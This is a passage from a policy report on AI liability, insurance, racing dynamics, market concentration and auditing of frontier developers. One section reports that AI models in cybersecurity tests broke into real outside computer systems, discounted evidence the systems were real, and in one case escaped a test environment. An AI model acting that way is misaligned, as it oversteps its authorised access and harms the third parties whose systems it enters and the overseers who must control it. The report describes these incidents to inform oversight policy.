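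For a well-funded newcomer, these sums are small. In the entry model, adding $70 million to a fixed cost of $1 billion reduces the number of firms from nine to eight. A developer with $500 million in assets, however, would have to spend 14 percent of them every year.

Having few assets also stops being an advantage when claims are frequent and modest. Both developers would have to pay a $2 million injury claim in full, and the larger one can spread the cost of its legal department over more sales. Having little to lose also doesn't keep a company in business, as Ross Intelligence's closure during its lawsuit showed.

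### Dangerous work and small companies

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards*, studied harms that take years to appear, such as cancer in workers exposed to carcinogens. Because the damages are large and come late, a company has both a reason and time to avoid paying them, for example by handing the dangerous step of production to a separate small company with little money. Ringleb and Wiggins analyzed the entry of small firms in the United States between 1967 and 1980, when liability for such harm expanded, and linked that expansion to a substantial change in how fast small corporations entered risky sectors.

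In a well-known example of this kind of handover, Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone itself in 1973 and hired Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran, to make it. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The government later fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth $32 by then and never paid.

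Alberini and Austin looked for the same pattern in toxic spills from 1987 to 1995. American states had different rules on who pays to clean up a contaminated site, and the number with strict liability rose from 27 to 40. States with bad spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, which partly explains why states with it appeared to have worse spills. After accounting for this, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability reduced the severity of spills. They also found signs that companies were moving risky work to smaller firms that were partly sheltered from liability. That evidence is indirect, because they had only state spill totals and no records of which companies had hired which firms.

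Strict liability can therefore improve safety overall and still encourage thinly funded companies. But more small companies do not necessarily mean more competition. Life Sciences, for example, bought its raw materials from Allied Chemical and sold the finished pesticide back to Allied, so the two did not compete.

### Aircraft, vaccines and implants

Liability can also drive companies with substantial assets out of a market. American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 private planes and business aircraft in 1978 but only about 930 in 1994. Planes last for decades, so an old manufacturer could face lawsuits over thousands of aircraft it had sold long before. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over light aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna then resumed production, and the industry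 shipped about 2,800 aircraft in 2000.

A new manufacturer has no old planes in the air, so the earlier rule had burdened incumbents more than newcomers. Yet newcomers also did well after 1994. Cirrus, which had started out selling kit planes, began delivering finished aircraft in 1999. The 1994 law was probably not the only reason for the recovery, because the economy was also growing strongly. Liability was also not the only cause of the earlier collapse, because fuel had become more expensive and buyers could choose from many used planes.

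Vaccine makers faced a different problem, because lawsuits over one cheap product put all their other assets at risk. In the early 1980s, parents sued over brain injuries that they attributed to the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew. The third estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine, as the Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011). In 1986 Congress created a program, funded by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured children without proof of fault. The program helped keep manufacturers in the market but did not bring in many new ones. Companies had been leaving the vaccine business since before the lawsuits, so liability can explain only part of the industry's concentration.

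*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, examines how lawsuits against material suppliers affected innovation in medical implants. Vitek, a small company, had made jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. When the implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont instead. DuPont won nearly every case but spent tens of millions of dollars on its defense, and it stopped supplying makers of permanent implants. Galasso and Luo found that patents for implants fell by about a third compared with patents for other medical devices. Patents for the materials did not fall significantly.

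Vitek's bankruptcy thus harmed implant makers that had nothing to do with it. Companies that sell AI start-ups computing power or access to a large model are in DuPont's position. If courts could hold these suppliers responsible for a bankrupt customer's accident, the suppliers would have good reason to turn risky customers away.

### Proposals for AI

American courts can already hold an AI developer liable for negligence. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published a model bill for states that would go much further. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or does more than $1 billion in property damage. It would apply to companies that have trained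 a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in California. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted on its own.

The bill does not require insurance or proof of funds, so a developer with little money would keep the advantage shown in the first row of the table. A training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million at the rental prices assumed earlier, so a developer could cross the threshold with far less than $4 billion to lose. The bill does extend liability to a parent company that manages AI model development day to day, which would make Allied Chemical's approach harder. A passive investor would owe nothing, so a wealthy company could finance a risky developer and keep its own assets safe as long as it stayed out of management.

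When several frontier developers contributed to a model, each could owe the full damages for harm it causes. Suppose two developers are equally responsible for $10 billion in harm, and one has only $500 million. Victims could collect the full $10 billion from the richer developer. It could then recover at most $500 million from its partner, so it would pay at least $9.5 billion itself. The richer developer would have to monitor its partner's safety or refuse to work with anyone who could not pay a fair share.

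Start-ups that build products on someone else's model would not be liable under the bill unless they are frontier developers themselves. The bill also exempts cloud providers and data suppliers, so they would have less reason to stop selling than DuPont did. But the company that trained the model could be liable for harm done through a customer's product, and the bill would void any contract that made the customer pay for that liability. The company could only charge more, impose safety conditions or refuse the customer.

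A companion proposal, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. It would also allow joint liability among the companies that develop and supply AI, which is less favorable to start-ups.

Members of Congress have proposed liability rules too. The SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as when an AI agent breaks into an outside company's computers while doing a task for someone else. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring federal product liability claims against companies that develop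 or deploy AI (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, but recent incidents with AI agents have led to new calls for one, according to Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026).

Other proposals would reduce liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* would protect frontier developers from some lawsuits over harm on a scale similar to that covered by the Future of Life Institute's bill. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and must publish safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill in April 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). This protection is worth most to wealthy developers, because bankruptcy already limits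 how much poorer ones can lose.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, worries that broad liability could end the rapid growth of American software. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he suggests, as one compromise, protecting developers that follow published industry practices. A start-up with a different approach to safety could still sell its product and rely on insurance. Published standards would also spare newcomers from guessing what a jury will consider reasonable, much as FDA guidelines helped later makers of medical devices. But if incumbents write the standards, they may choose practices they already follow and newcomers would find expensive.

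### The dispute over strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts ask too little of developers in negligence cases. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to treat AI cases the same way. A developer that does all the standard safety tests will probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were likely to fail. Under strict liability, the developer would have to consider whether to release the model at all.

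Weil accepts that this does not work for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. He would have courts award punitive damages (money beyond what the victims lost) when a smaller accident shows that a much larger one could have happened. Suppose the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If 1,000 such near misses happen for every catastrophe, courts could cover the full risk by charging $10 billion per near miss. If only ten happen, courts would have to charge $1 trillion per near miss. Anthropic, which had $146.6 billion at hand in September 2026, could afford to pay $10 billion but not $1 trillion. A developer with $500 million could not pay either amount, so near-miss damages would not remove its advantage unless it also had to carry insurance.

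In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends negligence, partly because it takes better account of a model's benefits to people other than the developer. Some of those benefits never become revenue for the developer, so under strict liability it could owe more than it earns from a model that does far more good than harm. But Ramakrishnan would make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something that would be a crime if a person did it, victims could take their case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness.

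Ramakrishnan also warns that liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers. A company that tests its model and finds a serious flaw has created evidence that a victim's lawyer can use against it. This probably matters most for large developers, because they do more safety research and have more money for a victim to collect. Ramakrishnan concludes that government officials or neutral experts also need the power to check how developers investigate risks.

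Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would greatly increase duplicate insurance. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover for their own injuries. If the developer's insurer also pays for those injuries, customers fund the same protection twice, through their own premiums and through the price of AI products. Geistfeld thinks strict liability could therefore leave the public worse off even if it made AI safer.

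The extra cost would rise with a model's use, so small developers would pay roughly in proportion to their sales. The objection is stronger for ordinary injuries than for catastrophes, since few people have enough insurance of their own to cover a disaster that kills hundreds and destroys billions of dollars in property.

### Who can get insurance?

Insurers are moving away from covering AI risks. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). One exclusion, from W.R. Berkley, would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Some insurers may never apply the exclusions they obtained. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to.

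Insurers have little data on AI accidents and cannot easily see how a customer uses a model. They also worry that claims will arrive together. A fire usually damages one warehouse, but a flaw in a popular model could injure the customers of thousands of businesses at once.

OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks. That is 3 percent of the harm in the worked example and a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay to settle claims over pirated books. Specialist insurers sell AI cover to other businesses, but with limits of $25 million to $50 million each.

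Large companies can set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its owner. Google, Microsoft and Meta have used captives for other digital risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. CSIS points out that a captive sets aside a company's own money and does little to spread the risk to anyone else. Captives therefore help only companies that already have the money. If a law required insurance and accepted captives, the largest developers could comply by moving their own funds into a subsidiary, while a start-up would depend on outside insurers, which are withdrawing coverage.

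Start-ups need insurance even where no law requires it, because many business customers refuse to buy from an uninsured supplier, as broadcasters did with documentary makers. The developer of a frontier model also gives little protection to start-ups that use it. OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A start-up that paid $200,000 in that period and then faced a $5 million claim could generally recover no more than $200,000 from OpenAI, although OpenAI offers broader protection against intellectual property claims.

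Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, think the concern about insurance is exaggerated. Many existing policies cover AI accidents because insurers haven't excluded them, and specialist cover is starting to grow. Cyber insurance began the same way and is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. That is good evidence that insurers will eventually sell AI policies, but it is less reassuring for a start-up that needs one now, since CSIS estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

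A large insurance market might still do little for safety. Officials once hoped that cyber insurers would reward companies for protecting their computers, as home insurers reward people for installing smoke detectors. Instead, most insurers sent customers long questionnaires and then set prices by revenue and industry. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) expect AI insurers to do the same because a model's safety is even harder to judge than a network's security. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer rules that require companies to report harms and test their systems.

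Insurance premiums based on revenue would be easy for a newcomer to afford, as royalties based on revenue are, because a company with few sales would pay little. But these premiums would be a poor measure of risk. A start-up with a dangerous model and no customers would pay far less than a careful developer with billions in sales.

### One insurer for a few developers

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout argues that insurance can make frontier AI safer if the government designs the market for it. He proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. One specialized insurer would cover a few major developers, ideally as a mutual owned by its customers. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and provide AI cover. He discloses this and says the company did not fund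 the research, but it could still benefit from a law that requires such insurance.

The proposal tries to avoid what went wrong in cyber insurance. Competing insurers can underprice a risk to win customers, and each has little reason to pay for safety research that its rivals can copy. A single insurer has neither problem, and its specialists could study a few developers closely and charge careful ones less. In a mutual, each developer would also help pay for the others' accidents, so it would want the others to be careful. Trout would ban pure captives so the richest developers couldn't avoid this scrutiny by insuring themselves.

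The insurance would need liability rules that make developers pay for accidents, because a company that owes nothing for an accident has no reason to buy much cover. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Weil and Arnold, 2025) made this point about proposals to rely on insurance alone. Trout therefore favors combining his plan with liability that does not depend on fault.

Joining a mutual could be much better for a newcomer than having to prove that it has $10 billion. Suppose five developers each take the precaution in the worked example, so that each has a 0.5 percent chance a year of causing $10 billion in harm. A fair premium for each is then $50 million a year, and a sixth developer could join for the same price.

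But the five premiums add up to only $250 million a year, so the mutual would need 40 years to save $10 billion. An accident could happen before then, even in the first year, so members would have to contribute capital or promise to pay afterward. If the five split the $10 billion equally, each would need $2 billion, four times what the developer with $500 million has.

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear reactor operators carry insurance and share the cost of a larger accident, up to a limit. The government originally promised to cover part of the bill. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare a similar arrangement for AI disasters too large for private insurers. If the government covered the largest losses, newcomers would need less capital, but taxpayers would bear a risk that developers had created. Weil objects to the cap on liability because it weakens the incentive to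 prevent the worst accidents, although it helps to compensate victims. An AI pool would also have far fewer members than the roughly 100 American reactors, so each would pay a larger share.

A mutual could also restrict entry directly. If developers must have insurance to operate and the incumbents own the only insurer, the incumbents decide who may compete with them. England's Stationers' Company had a comparable role in the book trade. The mutual could keep a newcomer out without rejecting it, by demanding years of safety records or setting a very high premium. These terms might be justified, since a new developer is harder to assess.

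Lawmakers could require the insurer to cover any developer that meets published conditions and to explain publicly how it sets premiums, with appeals heard by a regulator. They could also bar members' employees from decisions about applicants, who would otherwise have to show their unreleased models to competitors. Compulsory insurance could then remove the advantage of having little to lose without closing the market to newcomers that are careful but not rich. Without these protections, it would work like a release approval system run by the applicants' rivals.

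### Publishers of open-weight models

Liability is hardest to manage for a developer that lets anyone download its model, because the developer cannot see who uses the model, recall copies or charge risky users more. Under the Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill, it would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any use of the model, including use of versions that others had modified.

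Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion in harm. A company that sells access through its own servers and retires the model after a year would expect to pay $100 million in damages. A company that publishes the weights faces about a 4.9 percent chance over five years, or $490 million in expected damages, and may earn nothing directly from the model. But a publisher with only $500 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected loss would be about $25 million. The clause would discourage a wealthy publisher such as Nvidia much more than one with few assets.

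Liability might have little effect on Chinese publishers. Courts can hold a foreign developer liable for harm to Americans, but victims may be unable to collect if it has few assets in the United States, as Weil notes. A strict rule could therefore move open-weight publishing toward companies that victims cannot effectively sue. Compulsory insurance would not solve this, because a publisher beyond the courts' reach could decline to buy it.

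The bill would not cover many smaller open models. The largest Llama 3.1 model took less than half of the 10²⁶ training operations at which the bill applies, and universities are exempt. Negligence law would still apply to those who publish these models, and a court could ask whether publishing the weights was reasonable given what the publisher knew about the model's dangers. By Ramakrishnan's reasoning, the court should also consider the benefits to everyone who uses the model for free, which would not count under strict liability.

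## Would fewer developers be safer?

Data licenses, release approval and liability could each reduce the number of companies that build frontier models. Some people who worry about AI disasters would welcome that, because a company with fewer rivals has less reason to rush. Others expect a small group of powerful companies to become careless.

### The race to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early and influential model of the problem. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. A winner with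 a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of building a useful AI and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e, for enmity, is 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins and 1 for a team that would find a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it also runs an extra risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

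s = µ/(en)

up to the maximum of 1. Below that maximum, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. In a crowded race a team seldom wins, so the extra danger of its own AI seldom counts against it.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead over second place allows. For e = 0.5, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these chances of disaster:

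| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 6, two teams | µ = 6, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

When µ is 1, a team can make up for almost any lack of skill by skimping on safety, and five teams are more dangerous than two in every row of the table. When µ is 6, skill decides most races. Five teams are then safer than two if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the best of five teams is rarely weak. If capabilities are public, five teams are still more dangerous, because the leader usually has a smaller lead when there are more teams.

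Frontier developers are probably closer to the bottom row than the middle one. They keep their unreleased models secret but can test each other's released ones. So the reversal is a weak argument for having more developers.

### Close races and clear leads

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) changed the model's assumptions so that luck affects who wins a race between two states. In their model, the race is usually safer when each state knows the other's capabilities, because rivals that discover a wide gap between them compete less. This knowledge makes the race more dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees victory. The race also becomes more dangerous the more the loser's precautions matter. That applies to frontier AI, where a developer in third place could also cause a disaster.

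*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models two developers, one of which pays less for compute. In the model, a small discount can make a disaster more likely, but a large enough one makes it very unlikely, because the rival can no longer compete and the leader can afford to spend heavily on safety. A rule that cut the market from ten developers to three evenly matched ones would not give any of them that kind of lead.

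The main risk may come from the developer just behind the leader. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that a trailing competitor cuts corners on safety if it is very hostile to the leader and close enough to have a chance of winning. In the experiment described in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who fell behind in a simplified race made more unsafe choices. However, the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance, and the players risked only their own payoffs, not a disaster for everyone.

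*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a fixed pool of resources divided among firms racing to build AI with general human-level abilities. With more firms, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would hit a firm even if it had dropped out, so it may as well try to win.

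Gan (2026) models a similar race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. These are not forecasts, because Gan fitted the model to the 75 percent figure, which came from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

In Gan's comparison of policies, removing one of three labs lowers the risk from 75 to 53 percent. Keeping all three but slowing them by a year under a common rule lowers it to 47 percent. With no limit on the delay, the best common rule lowers it to 6 percent, but the labs then need 69 months for work that would otherwise take 18. If a government can limit the labs' speed directly, it has less reason to want fewer of them.

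Most of these models leave out anything rivals might do to make each other safer, so it is unsurprising that having fewer firms usually looks better in them.

### Counting the chances

A simpler argument for fewer developers needs no theory of racing. If each of n developers independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

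If each developer independently has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident, the chance of at least one accident is 3.0 percent with three developers and 9.6 percent with ten. Ten developers would be as safe as three only if each cut its own risk to about 0.3 percent.

But the developers' risks are not independent. Developers use similar training methods, hire from the same small group of researchers and copy each other's published work, so a single undiscovered flaw could affect all of them. Suppose half of each developer's 1 percent risk comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes. The total risk is then about 2.0 percent for three developers and 5.4 percent for ten. If all of the risk came from the shared flaw, the total would be 1 percent for any number of developers.

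If ten developers evenly split the work that three used to do, each does 30 percent as much as each of the three did. How total risk changes depends on how each developer's risk grows with the amount of work it does.

| How risk grows | One developer | Three developers | Ten developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the work | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| With the square of the work | 9% | 3% | 0.9% |

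If the largest models were disproportionately dangerous, the second row would apply, and concentrating the work in one company would triple the risk. The simple count is right only if each new developer adds to the total dangerous work instead of taking some from the others. A newcomer at the frontier probably does add to it, since each developer repeats much of what its rivals have already done. A company training small models adds very little.

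### What rivals can contribute

Competing developers can find each other's mistakes. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that such testing helps avoid blind spots peculiar to one company. If there are five developers instead of two, each has four competitors instead of one that might notice what its own tests missed. Those four are less useful if they all learned to test models in the same way.

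Having several developers also gives employees who object to a company's practices somewhere else to work. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021, partly because they disagreed about safety. Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, criticized its priorities when he resigned in 2024 and then joined Anthropic. If there were only one frontier developer, employees like these would have to leave the field or keep quiet. But Anthropic became one of OpenAI's main rivals, so the founders' departure may have sped up the race.

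A government may hesitate to punish a company it can't do without. In 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had grown so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because charges might damage the economy. When federal officials restricted Anthropic's newest models for 18 days in June 2026, its customers could turn to OpenAI or Google. Officials would have found the decision much harder without those alternatives.

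### Nuclear plants under new owners

The American nuclear industry became more concentrated within a few years. Starting in the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 reactors to independent power companies. The three largest companies ended up with more than a third of nuclear capacity. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) links these changes to a 10 percent rise in operating efficiency, which came mostly from reactors shutting down less often and for less time.

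The change in who paid for a shutdown seems to have mattered more than concentration, which explained very little of the improvement, Davis and Wolfram reported in an early draft. A regulated utility could usually pass the cost to its customers, but an independent owner lost about $120,000 in profit for every hour a typical plant stood idle, according to Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*. A week's shutdown would cost about $20 million.

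Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that utilities sold with those they kept and found that safety improved after the sales, though critics had feared that the new owners would neglect it to save money. The sold plants had fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

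Hausman thinks the owners took more care because an accident could lead to a long and expensive shutdown. She warns that the result might not hold without a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant. A frontier developer would have a similar incentive only if a regulator could stop it from selling an unsafe model.

Nuclear operators also police each other. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect every American plant. The institute grades each plant from 1 to 5 and tells chief executives how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argued that operators accepted this scrutiny because an accident at one plant could turn the public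 against all of them.

Dozens of companies took part from the start, so peer review did not require a concentrated industry, but it did need the backing of a government regulator. The institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. AI developers might also find it harder to show each other their problems because they compete for the same customers, whereas most utilities had local monopolies when they founded the institute.

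### Does competition make banks take risks?

Economists have argued about a similar question in banking for decades. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), Michael Keeley proposed that competition had made American banks more reckless. A bank protected from competition expects years of good profits, which it would lose if it failed. When competition reduces those profits, the bank has less reason to avoid risk.

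Suppose a bank can make a bet with an even chance of gaining $50 million or failing. If its future profits are worth $100 million, the bet loses $25 million on average, so the bank refuses. If competition has cut those profits to $20 million, the bet is worth $15 million to the owners, and deposit insurance covers much of what depositors would lose. Keeley found that large banks with more market power held more capital and paid lower interest on uninsured borrowing, which suggests lenders thought them safer.

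John Boyd and Gianni De Nicolò disputed this theory in 2005. They argued that a bank with little competition can charge higher interest, and borrowers who pay more have to take bigger risks to make a profit, so more of them default. They and Abu Al Jalal then studied about 2,500 American banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 developing and emerging economies, and found that banks in more concentrated markets were more likely to fail.

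In *Bank Concentration, Competition, and Crises* (2006), Thorsten Beck, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Ross Levine compared banking crises in 69 countries from 1980 to 1997. Countries with more concentrated banking had fewer crises, but so did countries with fewer legal restrictions on competition. A market can be concentrated because a few firms do well or because the law keeps others out, and the two may affect safety differently. Licensing rules would concentrate AI in the second way, and legal restrictions on competition went with more crises in this study, though the countries also differed in many other respects.

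Keeley's argument could apply to a frontier developer that expects large profits for years, since a disaster would destroy those profits. But the developer may also believe that whoever gets ahead now will collect most of them, which gives it a reason to hurry.

### Boeing and its only large rival

Boeing and Airbus make nearly all of the world's large passenger jets. In 2010 Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320, and the next year American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy it. Boeing responded by updating the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new plane. The resulting 737 MAX had software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and American regulators grounded the model for 20 months.

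In 2016, well before the crashes, Boeing surveyed staff who approved parts of its designs on the regulator's behalf. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee, 39 percent of those who answered perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it. That is a sign of poor safety culture, which is the set of habits and incentives that determine whether people report, heed and fix hazards.

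Competition from Airbus alone was enough to make Boeing rush. Airbus had already sold its production for years ahead when the crashes happened, so airlines had few alternatives, and this protected Boeing from losing more customers. Still, flying became far safer over the decades in which mergers and exits reduced the makers of large jets to two. Boeing's failure is good evidence that a two-firm market can be dangerous, but it does little to show that more manufacturers would have prevented the crashes.

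### When AI models left their tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a setup error had given them access to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed their models also entered other companies' systems during tests. Reuters reported in December that OpenAI had disclosed an escape from a test environment too.

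These four companies are among the five that use the most compute for frontier AI, and all of them employ safety specialists. Their size and money did not prevent a basic failure to keep tests separate from the outside world. Similar failures at several companies are also a reason to doubt that their risks are independent.

The incidents can't show whether large developers are more careless than small ones, because small developers run fewer tests of this kind, use less capable models, and may lack the staff to notice an intrusion. Anthropic published a critical account of its own models' behavior, as a company with a good safety culture should, but outsiders can't tell how much remains undisclosed. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organizations cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts, and complained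 that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. They asked for binding government standards and independent audits, but did not ask for fewer companies.

### What competitors may agree to do

A small group of developers might find it easier to slow down together. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon expressed support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would slow down without a government or a contract.

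In their model, a disaster ends both firms' profits, and its probability depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved ahead of safety research. Both firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high, neither does, and a leader that has gone too far pauses. At levels in between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide new capabilities for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Openness between the two firms therefore helps them slow down, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' model it often increases the danger.

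Developers that want a firmer commitment have to consider antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason," weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to pause development restricts output, so a court might condemn it even if its only purpose was safety. In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed four ways to arrange a pause, which Felstead examines.

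| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides alone to pause | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause if any model fails a safety test | High, because a court could treat it as an output restriction |
| Each developer signs separately with the same auditor, who tells all of them when to pause | Uncertain, though objective tests could help to justify it |
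| A law requires the pause | None |

Fudenberg and Koh's firms would fall in the first row, since each slows down only because it expects the other to.

Felstead thinks most other safety cooperation, such as sharing incident reports or testing each other's models, is probably legal. Developers may still avoid it because the rules are unclear and an investigation would be expensive. Private companies can also sue, and winning plaintiffs can usually collect three times their losses. Federal agencies published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 but withdrew them in December 2024.

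Those guidelines had generally protected joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for it. A collaboration between two of five comparable developers could have met that standard, but one between two of four could not, because only two others would remain. Having fewer developers may therefore make cooperation harder to defend in court, even though it would be easier to organize.

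Congress could clear up some of the uncertainty. A 1993 law already requires courts to judge research joint ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to actual losses for ventures that notify the government, but it does not cover output restrictions. Felstead suggests adding a narrow exception for temporary safety pauses. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law, and the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information about risks from frontier models.

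The signatories of the White House accord of September 2026 promised to meet regularly and set safety standards. Gan notes that these meetings may also raise antitrust concerns, although the commitments cover safety controls, not the speed of development. If Congress limited that speed, developers would not need an agreement that might be illegal, and the limit could apply whether there were three companies or ten.

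## Can auditors stay independent with only a few developers to audit?

A safety rule, such as a limit on the speed of AI development, works only if someone outside the company can check that the company is complying. External auditors do this by examining a developer's safety claims and practices. They usually depend on the companies they audit for income and information, and an industry of three or four developers would give them very few clients.

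### What an audit checks

A tester gives a model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and measures how well it does them. An auditor also checks whether the company's claims about safety are true. Suppose a developer claims that only 40 employees can copy its model's parameters. An auditor would need the access records to verify this, because using the model wouldn't show who can copy its parameters. The auditor would probably also want to interview some of the 40.

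*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the model, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Anthropic's models broke into outside computers in 2026 partly because of how the company had set up its tests. An audit of the company's practices might have caught that problem, but a test of the finished model would not have.

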